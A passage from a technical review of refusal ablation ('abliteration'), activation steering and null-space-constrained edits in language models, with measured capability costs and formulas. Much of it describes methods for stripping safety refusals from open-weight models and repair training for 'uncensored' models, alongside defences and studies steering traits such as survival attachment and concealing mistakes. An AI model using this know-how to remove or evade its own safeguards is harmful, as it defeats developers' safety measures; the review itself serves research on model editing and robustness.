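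How closely refusal is tied to other abilities also depends on training. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to give longer refusals, which lowered their MMLU scores by 0.5% to 1.3% before any ablation. After ablation, their refusal rates stayed above 90%, while those of ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 points. Ablation also damaged the specially trained models more, and none of them stayed fully coherent. The study suggests that the training had tied refusal to the models' general functioning. If so, developers can make refusal harder to separate from other abilities, and the capability loss measured in one model may be a poor guide to the loss in a model trained to refuse differently.

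### Norm-preserving and projected variants

Many refinements of directional ablation still remove a single direction but try to reduce the side effects. Ablation can shorten weight vectors, and shortening many of them changes the scale of the activations that later layers receive. Norm-preserving ablation therefore stretches each vector back to its original length. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the weight vector (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the length from 2.24 to 1. Stretching the result back to length 2.24 gives (1.79, −1.34).

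The correction can distort abilities that plain ablation leaves unchanged. In the example, the ability that reads along (1, 0) gets 1.79, much closer to its original 2 than the 0.8 it gets after plain ablation. But the ability that reads along (0.8, −0.6), which plain ablation didn't affect, now gets 2.24 instead of 1.0. In a real model, each vector usually has only a small part along r, so the stretching should be much milder.

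Projected ablation aims to reduce the second bracket of the cost formula, the amount of an ordinary activation that lies along r. The difference of means, r, can have a component along the harmless average, and removing r then disturbs the model on every harmless request. The projected variant first subtracts that component from r. If the harmless average points along (1, 0), then r = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling. Ablating the new direction turns (2, 1) into (2, 0), so the ability that reads along (1, 0) keeps its full value. *Projected Abliteration*, an article proposing the variant, argues that the usual direction combines a push towards refusal with a push away from compliance. An editor who wants compliance has no reason to remove the second part, and the article predicts that removing it would harm the model.

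The reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Young notes that both variants are documented mainly in blog posts. Another group of variants adds a null-space constraint to protect the model's behavior on chosen inputs.

Young's 2026 study also shows how a correction can go wrong. In some models, each layer multiplies every coordinate of its output by a learned gain before adding the output to the residual stream. This can bring back part of the direction that the edit removed. For example, gains of 1 and 2 turn the cleaned output (0.8, −0.6) into (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along r.

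Young corrected a norm-preserving edit for these gains in four models. In two of them, average scores over five tests fell sharply, by 8.1 points in OLMo-2-32B and 21.4 in Gemma-4-31B, although both edits had passed Young's first-token KL limit. The Gemma edit caused the 53.0-point loss on HumanEval. It also lowered the score on a second programming test by 33.6 points, but lowered MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores by only about 10 points each. By comparison, the 42 edits in the main study changed average scores by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

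The correction also removed more refusals. The Gemma model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19.9 points lower than under the uncorrected edit, which might explain some of the extra damage. In the OLMo model, though, the refusal rate was only 3.1 points lower, while ability fell by 8.1 points. Removing more refusals also doesn't necessarily reduce ability more. Four publicly released edits of the models in the study left fewer refusals than Young's best versions of the same models, and their average scores stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

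### Removing only false refusals

Wang and colleagues wanted a model to stop refusing harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. They computed the usual refusal direction v, then computed a second direction w by subtracting the average activation on plainly harmless requests from the average on harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Simply removing w didn't work. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it raised compliance with the hardest harmless requests from 14.8% to 100%, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two directions overlapped, so removing one removed part of the other. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the shared part first:

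w' = w − λ v vᵀ w.

With λ = 1, w' is at right angles to v, so removing w' leaves the component along v unchanged. Compliance with harmful requests then rose to only 3.1%. Compliance with the hardest harmless requests reached 65.6%, so protecting refusals of harmful requests meant losing about two-fifths of the improvement on harmless ones.

In tests on five models, the edit raised compliance with the hardest harmless requests by 13 to 51 points. It raised compliance with harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a set that wasn't used to find the directions, by at most 2 points. All ten scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge fell, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points, which suggests a small but real loss of capability. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the scores may not reflect damage to long written answers.

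Changing the system prompt had larger side effects. Wang and colleagues also gave the five models Llama 2's default safety instructions, which made most of them refuse more harmless requests and lowered their ARC-Challenge scores by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

Lowering λ leaves more of the shared part in w', so the edit removes more refusals of both kinds. In one example, a user asked how to cut the heads off fish they were cooking. With λ at 1, the model refused, calling this unsafe and unhygienic. As λ decreased, it first answered with warnings about harm to the fish and then gave plain instructions. MMLU accuracy stayed flat across the range of λ. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having discarded directions that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much.

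The two kinds of refusal were easier to separate in some models than in others. Lowering λ in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made it answer many of the harmless requests it had refused, but few of the harmful ones. In three other models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compliance with harmful requests rose faster.

### The same models under different tools

Young's 2025 comparison of editing tools offers some evidence on whether a more elaborate search for the edit reduces capability loss, but it can't settle the question. One tool automatically optimized its settings over many trials to keep both refusals and KL divergence low, while two others made a single pass. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, for the three models that had baseline scores.

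| Model | Optimized tool | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | −7.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Much of the difference comes from which model was edited. The optimized tool barely harmed Mistral but badly harmed Yi, and without Yi its average loss would be 2.3 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the Yi loss is far outside the noise, the DeepSeek loss is slightly outside it, and the rest are within it. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the average loss was less than a point for all three tools.

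A low KL divergence did not guarantee a small loss on GSM8K. Of the eight models that Young measured with the optimized tool, DeepSeek had the lowest divergence, 0.043, but lost 4.5 points, while Mistral had a divergence of 0.317 and lost 0.2 points.

These figures don't show that single-pass tools cause less capability loss, because Young didn't match the tools' refusal rates and reported them only for the optimized tool. After editing with that tool, DeepSeek and Mistral each still refused 16 of every 100 harmful requests, and Yi refused 25. The single-pass tools may have left many more refusals. Young acknowledges that the results also reflect differences in the tools' default settings and computing budgets, and recommends comparing tools at matched refusal rates.

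### A side effect in a task with nothing to refuse

Fafuła found a side effect of ablation in a task that never triggered refusals. Across 21,600 forecasts over 18 weeks, two ablated models predicted rises in Warsaw shares 7 to 12 points more often than their originals. The 95% intervals were 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła had registered the hypothesis before collecting the data.

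A rising market can't explain the gap, because both versions of each model read the same reports about the same shares. The ablated models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. None of the models had any skill at forecasting, so the edit changed how optimistic they were but not how well they forecast. When asked to criticise their own forecasts, both ablated models used fewer words of doubt and more terms such as "although" and "despite". This result is less certain because Fafuła chose the word list after the run.

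Part of the apparent effect in an early run came from the chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model receives. The ablated Gemma model came with an older template than the original model's, and the older template garbled the system prompt by wrapping it in programming brackets and printing codes in place of line breaks. Fafuła discovered this by checking the text token by token, discarded the run, and repeated all 5,400 forecasts with the original template. In an earlier pilot, the two versions had been compressed with different software, and the pilot's main finding didn't hold up in a clean comparison. Anyone measuring how much a downloaded edit harms a model's performance should therefore check that the edited model receives the same text as the original and stores its weights in the same way.

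The experiment didn't include removing a random direction as a control, so it can't show that the refusal direction in particular carries optimism. Both ablated models also came from one editor, huihui-ai, whose procedure isn't fully public. *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation*, another LessWrong post, examined a script from the same editor and found that it computes a single candidate direction by a rule of thumb, without the screening that Arditi and colleagues used. If the editor used a similar script on Fafuła's models, a better-chosen direction might have produced a smaller shift.

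### Repair by preference training

If ablation has damaged a model, the editor can train it further. In *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, Labonne (2024) tried this on Daredevil-8B, a model made by merging several versions of Llama 3. Labonne chose DPO as a lighter alternative to supervised fine-tuning, which seemed to damage Llama 3 too easily.

For each pair of answers in DPO training, let s⁺ be the log-probability that the model gives to the preferred answer and s⁻ the log-probability it gives to the rejected one, and let the subscript "ref" mark the same quantities for a frozen reference model. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the standard loss for one pair as

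L = −log σ(β[(s⁺ − s⁻) − (s⁺_ref − s⁻_ref)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss responds. The value in square brackets is how much further the model favours the preferred answer than the reference does. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so this value is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the value grows to 2, σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The push from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ, so it weakens as the model learns to favour the better answer.

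The reference in this formula is normally a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began, which in a repair is the ablated model. DPO therefore doesn't pull the weights back towards the unedited model. Lost abilities can return only if the preference pairs happen to exercise them.

*NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, the model card for the repaired model, gives scores at all three stages:

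| Stage | Average | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 55.87 | 44.13 | 73.52 | 59.05 | 46.77 |
| After ablation | 55.06 | 43.29 | 73.33 | 57.47 | 46.17 |
| After repair | 55.87 | 43.73 | 73.60 | 59.36 | 46.80 |

The average fell by 0.81 points and then returned to its original value. AGIEval, which uses questions from human exams, regained only about half of its 0.84-point loss. Labonne reports that the repaired model didn't improve on GSM8K, which isn't in the table, and suggests that the preference data needed more mathematics. That explanation is consistent with how DPO works. The model card gives no error bars, so a loss of less than a point could be partly noise.

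TruthfulQA accounts for about half of the drop across the four sets of tests and nearly 60% of the recovery. Wang and colleagues' experiment showed that TruthfulQA scores can rise when a model becomes more cautious, so the training may have made the model more truthful, or it may have restored some of the caution that ablation removed. Counting refusals before and after the repair would help to show which happened, but Labonne calls the final model fully uncensored without giving a count.

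The recovery may not be a repair at all. Preference training can raise the scores of an undamaged model too, so the editor needs a control arm, in which the unablated model gets the same training. If C is a test score, the part of the gain that is specific to repair is

[C(ablated, trained) − C(ablated)] − [C(original, trained) − C(original)].

Labonne's training raised the ablated model's score by 0.81 points, but neither the article nor the model card reports how much the same training would have raised the original Daredevil-8B's score. The published scores therefore don't show how much of the gap opened by ablation the training closed. It closed all of the gap if it would not have improved the original, and none if it would have improved the original by 0.81 points too.

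Further training may also bring refusals back, because DPO trains the model towards the preferred answers, which can include refusals. In *The Reasoning Trap*, for example, the preferred answers included honest abstentions when a model lacked the tool it needed, and the rejected answers included needless refusals. A dataset with many such abstentions could undo part of an ablation, though many needless refusals among the rejected answers could reduce false refusals further.

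*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) removes refusals by editing the model's weights, then trains the model in one of two ordinary ways. One is supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset in which the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of answers are explicit refusals. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a scoring model that gives harmful answers low scores. The main finding is that an edited behaviour can return even when training doesn't reverse the edit to the weights, presumably because the model learns another way to produce it.

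Repair training could plausibly bring refusals back without using r. Young's 2026 review cites a defence that randomly ablates a model's refusal direction during training, which teaches the model to rebuild refusal without it. Even if the weights still write nothing along r after the repair, the model may refuse again, so an editor has to count refusals again.

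## Steering activations while the model runs

Ablation and repair training produce new weights, whereas activation steering changes only the activations, each time the model runs. The simplest version is crude because it adds the same vector to the activations for every input. More careful versions steer only some inputs, or rotate the activations instead of adding to them.

### Building and adding the vector

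The editor starts with examples that differ mainly in the target behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on another. Two prompts also differ in wording and topic, though, and the vector picks up those differences too. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs:

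v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation at one layer when question i comes with an answer that shows the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation when the same question comes with the opposite answer. Because both contain the same question, its content mostly cancels out. While the model runs, the editor replaces each activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. The same procedure can target refusal, a personality trait or a social bias.

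Ablation sets an activation's component along a direction to zero, whereas addition shifts it by a fixed amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this shift is the same however much of the behaviour is already present. If v has length 1 and α is 4, addition moves a component of 1 along v to 5. It also moves a component of 6 to 10, although that activation may have needed no change.

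The editor also has to choose which layer to steer. Raj tried every layer of four models and found that steering worked best between 35% and 52% of the way through three of them, but between 63% and 70% of the way through the fourth. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got the best results about a third of the way through a Llama model and halfway through a Qwen model. Steering very early or very late layers worked poorly, presumably because the early ones don't yet represent the behaviour well and the late ones leave little computation for the vector to influence. The best layer differs between models, so the editor has to repeat the search for each one. Raj chose layers by effect alone, but the layer with the largest effect may not be the one with the smallest capability loss.

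Another choice is which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to conceal its own mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. Steering both the prompt and the response raised its honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, while steering only the response raised it to 38. Responses were slightly less coherent when both were steered, scoring 89 out of 100 compared with 91. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

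### Strength and rotation

A value of α means little on its own, because the residual stream usually grows longer as each layer adds to it. Raj therefore reports strength relative to the stream:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. If v has length 5 and α is 2, the editor adds a vector of length 10. That gives η = 0.2 where the average activation has length 50, but only 0.05 where it has length 200.

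Relative size matters because many current models, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*, rescale each activation to a standard length before the attention and MLP parts use it. The activation's direction then matters more than its length. If v is at right angles to h, adding it turns the activation by arctan η, which is about 11° at η = 0.2 and 45° at η = 1. After rescaling, every other component is multiplied by 1/√(1 + η²), which is 0.98 at η = 0.2 and 0.71 at η = 1. Strong steering can therefore weaken every other signal in the stream, even if v overlaps with none of them.

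Vu and Nguyen avoid this by rotating activations within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the refusal direction. The other, b₂, is at right angles to it and captures how estimates of the refusal direction vary between layers. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the method keeps its length but turns it to a chosen angle θ:

h' = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

For example, if p is (3, 4), its length is 5. Setting θ to 0° changes p to (5, 0), 90° changes it to (0, 5), and 180° changes it to (−5, 0). The rest of the activation and the activation's total length stay the same. An editor can use the same angle at every layer without adjusting it for the size of the stream. But the rotation erases any information carried by p's original angle, so it can damage an ability that uses the plane.

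An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction. Vu and Nguyen tested it on six models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, at 36 angles around the circle. Refusals rose and fell with the angle, while scores on small versions of six ability tests mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was the exception, losing accuracy over about a third of the circle. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have to fit several features into the same plane, which would be a form of entanglement. Each ability test had only 100 questions, so a loss of a few points would probably not have shown up.

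### Steering within a capability budget

Raj's study gives the fullest picture of how much capability a model loses under plain addition when an editor sets a budget in advance. It covers four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama models, one Mistral and one Qwen) and seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user), hallucination, acceptance of correction by human operators, attachment to the model's own survival, preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, making 56 cases at each budget.

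In each case, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within the limit. If no strength qualified, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then tested each nonzero setting on new questions to see whether the behaviour still changed and the losses stayed within the limit.

| Capability budget | Nonzero settings | Passed both tests | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 cases |
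|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept their losses within the budget. Some of these failures probably reflect noise, as Raj acknowledges. MMLU and HellaSwag each had 1,500 new questions. If steering switched 5% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the loss would be about ±1.1 points, so an edit that did no damage would usually fail. Raising the budget from 3 points to 5 helped much less than raising it from 1 to 3.

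Steering had modest effects. Raj gave the model two answers and measured the probability it assigned to the one that showed the behaviour. Across the 109 nonzero settings, steering moved this probability in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions.

To check that the learned directions caused these changes, Raj compared each setting with 20 random vectors of the same length. Raj also tested random vectors scaled to change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence, and vectors rebuilt after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. The average effect was close to zero in all three controls, so neither the size of the vector nor general disruption explains the change in behaviour. However, Raj applied these controls only to the target behaviour, so it is unclear whether a random vector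 of the same size would have damaged the model's abilities just as much.

Abilities outside the budget declined more. At the 3-point budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the fall was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Each case used 64 questions, so if 15% of answers changed, the interval for a single case would be about ±9.5 points, and many real losses could not be confirmed. The average is more reliable than any single case, but less reliable than it would be if the cases had not all used the same questions. Larger values of η tended to go with larger losses on GSM8K, and more strongly with worse prediction of ordinary text. As with ablation, performance on written solutions fell more than multiple-choice scores, so a budget based only on multiple-choice tests gives little protection to abilities that depend on long answers.

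Refusal steering also transferred poorly to free-form answers. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and a model judge scored the responses from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered score. Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. In Llama 3.1, steering away from refusal also left 7 of the 24 responses unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, and 24 prompts per model is a small sample. The transfer may have been weak because Raj built and tuned the vectors using pairs of supplied answers, so they could partly encode a preference between options rather than the act of refusing.

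### Side effects on other behaviours

Ability tests can't show how steering one behaviour affects another. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 billion to 12 billion parameters (two Gemma and one Qwen). They could reliably steer 47 to 52 of the behaviours in each model. For each behaviour, they found the widest range of steering strengths that didn't produce broken text and generated answers at five strengths within it. A model judge then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

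Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale across the full range of steering strengths. Steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, so the larger changes are not a general effect of perturbing the activations.

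A single pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. For example, steering towards initiative also tended to produce longer explanations and less concise answers. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

As with Fafuła's results, entanglement could explain these side effects, but so could imprecise vectors. For instance, if a vector for thoroughness comes from examples that are also longer, it will partly be a vector for length. Reducing the steering strength would probably not improve the trade-off much, because the effects were roughly proportional to strength within the tested range. Halving the strength would roughly halve both the intended change and the side effects.

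The side effects were often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A common shortcut is to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between two vectors, which measures how closely they point the same way. This similarity is the same whichever vector the editor uses, so it can't predict opposite effects. The best version of this method explained at most 23% of the variation.

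Ong and colleagues had more success predicting side effects from about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary, unsteered responses per model. They estimated a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a direction rⱼ that detects behaviour j at the later layer. The forecast for behaviour j is then

rⱼᵀ W v.

For the 10% of side effects with the strongest forecasts, the forecasts got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecasts were worse at predicting which effects would be largest, because size depended mostly on which behaviour was affected. Someone editing a model could use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still have to test them.

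Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering an apparently unrelated trait can also weaken a model's refusals. In five of their six models, they could predict this effect from the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in the models they tested. A small overlap therefore does not show that refusals are unaffected, and the editor should count refusals before and after steering any trait.

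### Steering only when a detector responds

An editor can limit capability loss by leaving most inputs unsteered. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) use a condition vector to detect a type of request. The method adds the refusal vector only if the activations match the condition vector closely enough. The editor can also reverse the rule, for example to make a legal assistant refuse everything except legal questions.

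The expected capability loss is roughly the share of ordinary inputs that set off the detector, multiplied by the loss when steering is active. If steering lowers the score by 20 points on the questions it affects, but affects only 5% of a test's questions, the loss on the whole test is about 1 point. Overall loss can therefore stay small even with a quite damaging vector, as long as the detector is accurate. Lee and colleagues warn that the results are highly sensitive to settings such as the detector's threshold.

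In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 50 harmful requests that each of four models had answered, then used steering to make the model refuse them. For each request, they wrote 19 harmful variations and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or some of its harmful words. The harmless prompts are hard for a detector because they resemble the harmful requests it is meant to catch.

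They compared unconditional steering with Lee and colleagues' CAST and AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength according to how harmful a request appears. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, the percentage of harmless prompts it didn't refuse, and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Unsteered | Unconditional | CAST | AdaSteer |
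|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 / – | 95.6 / 66.8 / −20.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 / −3.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 / −2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 / – | 89.9 / 63.2 / −21.6 | 67.5 / 91.4 / −1.2 | 77.2 / 96.0 / −11.9 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 / – | 88.4 / 47.8 / −6.2 | 81.5 / 70.8 / −0.1 | 88.5 / 65.3 / −5.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 / – | 87.1 / 28.4 / −17.2 | 58.5 / 76.8 / −0.5 | 87.6 / 86.7 / −4.0 |

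Unconditional steering lowered MMLU accuracy by 16.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 for CAST. But the models refused fewer harmful prompts with CAST (72.5% on average) than with unconditional steering (90.3%), so CAST may have lowered accuracy less partly because its effect was weaker.

AdaSteer and unconditional steering made Gemma and Llama refuse almost the same number of harmful prompts, which makes comparing the methods on these models fairer. In Gemma, AdaSteer lowered the MMLU score by 4.0 points, compared with 17.2 for unconditional steering, and led to far fewer refusals of harmless prompts. In Llama, AdaSteer also reduced false refusals, but the MMLU loss was nearly the same with both methods.

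Much of the damage from conditional steering didn't show up in MMLU scores. CAST lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by less than 0.1 points but raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 26.3 points. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they may seldom trigger the detector. An editor also needs to test harmless requests near the detector's boundary. Canesse and colleagues also tested *AlphaSteer* (2025), which uses a null-space constraint to protect harmless inputs.

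Herbster and colleagues applied the condition to individual tokens. They trained a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses, and used its boundary to decide which activations to change. Let ρ be an activation's component along the honesty direction, and m the boundary. Both methods leave the activation unchanged if ρ is at least m. Below the boundary, target steering moves ρ to a fixed value s, while mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ), a push proportional to the distance from the boundary, with α setting its strength. If m = 0, s = 10 and α = 4, an activation at −0.1 is pushed by 10.1 under target steering but only 0.8 under mirror steering.

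They compared both methods with fixed addition in Llama-3.3-70B. A malicious system prompt made the model either dishonest or dismissive of users in distress, and they steered it back towards honesty or compassion. Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion. The MMLU changes are relative to the unsteered score of 82.2%.

| Method | Honesty score | MMLU change | Compassion score | MMLU change |
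|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | 75 | about −13 | 78 | about −7 |
| Target steering | 77 | −16.4 | 75 | −3.9 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | −3.3 | 71 | −0.1 |

Using target steering for honesty lowered scores by 16 points because many neutral activations, including those on exam questions, fell below the honesty boundary, and the method moved all of them to the distant target. In Qwen3.6-27B the drop was only about 0.6 points, so a boundary that works in one model may not suit another.

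Mirror steering caused the least capability loss, but it also had the smallest effect on both traits. For each trait, methods with larger effects caused larger losses. Because the methods weren't compared at equal effect sizes, these results alone can't show that mirror steering is more precise.

Their other experiments provide better evidence. In Qwen, both conditional methods restored more compassion than fixed addition, scoring 77 and 78 compared with 71. They lowered MMLU scores by at most about 2.5 points, while fixed addition lowered them more. When the malicious prompt made Llama abusive, fixed addition and target steering restored similar levels of civility, at 85 and 83 out of 100. A judge then compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary requests, where a 50% win rate for the steered model would mean no loss. With target steering, the win rate stayed between 44%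 and 51% at every strength, while with fixed addition it fell to 6% at the strength that had restored civility. Herbster and colleagues measured civility and win rates at slightly different layers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Control over the running model

Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, switching it off restores the original model exactly. An operator can use different strengths for different users, lower the strength if a problem appears, or combine steering with a detector. The extra computation is small. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B took between 60.6 and 61.3 milliseconds per token with steering and 60.9 without it, a difference within measurement noise. They tested one request at a time, so the figures don't show whether steering slows a server that handles many requests together.

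The main drawback is that the editor must control the software that runs the model. Someone who uses a closed model through a company's API can't reach its activations, which leaves prompting or the company's fine-tuning service. If a developer releases open weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the steering code, and so without the refusals it added.

An editor can make constant steering permanent by adding αv to the model as a bias, a fixed set of numbers that a layer adds to its output. The edit is then saved with the weights, but users can no longer adjust it as easily. A constant bias can't reproduce conditional steering, because it adds the same vector whatever the input.

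## Constraining an edit to leave protected inputs unchanged

A null-space constraint shapes an edit so that it has no effect on a chosen sample of protected inputs. Unlike conditional steering, which protects harmless inputs by using a detector to decide when to steer, it doesn't need a separate detector. The constraint can apply to both weight changes and steering. A mathematical proof guarantees the protection only for the sampled inputs, and in practice the guarantee holds only approximately.

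### How the projection works

Suppose an editor wants to add Δ to a layer's weight matrix W. The editor first runs the unedited model on text that it should keep handling in the same way, such as mathematics problems or harmless requests, and records the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK,

so the layer's output on every protected input stays the same, however large Δ is. If every edited layer meets this condition, each one passes on the same values as before, and the whole model processes the protected text exactly as it did before the edit.

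An ordinary edit won't meet the condition, so the editor replaces Δ with ΔP, where P is a projection matrix that removes the part of each row that acts on the protected inputs. To build P, the editor computes KKᵀ, a square matrix that stays small even if K has 100,000 columns, and finds its eigenvectors (the directions it stretches without turning). Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the protected inputs along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no protected input has any component in that direction. If the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, then P = ÛÛᵀ.

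For example, suppose the inputs have three dimensions and the protected ones are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The rows of KKᵀ are (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and its eigenvalues are about 2.62, 0.38 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (0, 0, 1), so P keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero. Suppose one row of Δ is (0.5, −0.2, 0.9). Without the projection, this row would change the layer's output by 0.5 on the first protected input and by 0.3 on the second. The projection turns the row into (0, 0, 0.9), which changes neither output.

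The protection also covers any weighted sum of the sampled inputs, such as (3, 1, 0), but not harmless inputs that can't be written as such a sum. If the sample omits the harmless input (0, 0, 0.5), the projected row still shifts the output on it by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, as much as the original row does.

### Where the guarantee stops

The constraint can also weaken the edit. Suppose a harmful request produces the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The original row shifts the output by 0.24, but the projected row shifts it by only 0.09. Restoring the full shift requires multiplying the projected row by 2.67. The protected outputs still don't change, but the shift on the unsampled harmless input grows from 0.45 to 1.2. A constrained edit that is scaled up to have the same effect as an unconstrained one can therefore do more damage outside the sample.

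The projection removes little of the edit if harmful requests produce activations with a large component outside the protected directions, but most of it if the target behaviour and the protected abilities rely on largely the same directions.

Real activations vary a little in almost every direction, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Adding (0, 0, 0.5) to the sample in the example raises the third eigenvalue from 0 to 0.25. This leaves no null space, so an exact projection would delete the whole edit. Editors therefore treat small eigenvalues as zero. A cut-off of 0.3 allows the edit, but the edit then changes the output on (0, 0, 0.5) by 0.45, even though that input is in the protected sample.

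With a cut-off, the edit can shift the outputs on protected inputs, but only by a bounded amount. If τ is the cut-off and δ is a row of the projected edit, the squared shifts on all the protected inputs add up to at most τ‖δ‖². In the example, the bound is 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.243 and the actual sum is 0.45² ≈ 0.203. A larger edit therefore allows larger shifts, whereas an exact null space would keep them at zero for an edit of any size. Eigenvalues also grow with the size of the activations and the number of sampled inputs, so the same cut-off can be strict in one model and loose in another.

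A small sample of protected inputs may omit some abilities entirely, while a large and varied one restricts the edit more. In Abliterlitics' comparison, the version of Gemma edited with null-space abliteration left many more GSM8K problems unanswered than the original model did. This may be because the protected sample didn't represent activations late in a long chain of reasoning.

### Editing facts with AlphaEdit

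The recent refusal methods build on a technique for changing facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat one matrix in an MLP as a memory. The matrix's input encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Game was held in", and its output encodes the answer, "Paris". They build P from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, with an eigenvalue cut-off of 0.01, and then choose the Δ that minimises

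‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the inputs and desired outputs for the new facts, and Kₚ holds the inputs for facts edited earlier. The first term inserts the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. An older method, MEMIT, adds a penalty for disturbing the sampled facts instead of using a projection, so it can disturb some of them to fit the new facts better.

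Fang and colleagues tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit with 2,000 edits that inserted false facts, such as a different capital for France. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, preferred the new answer in 98.6% of cases after MEMIT and 99.8% after AlphaEdit. The score on neighbouring facts, which should not have changed, fell 19.5 points with MEMIT, from 83.1% to 63.6%. AlphaEdit's constraint limited the drop to 7.6 points, leaving the score at 75.5%.

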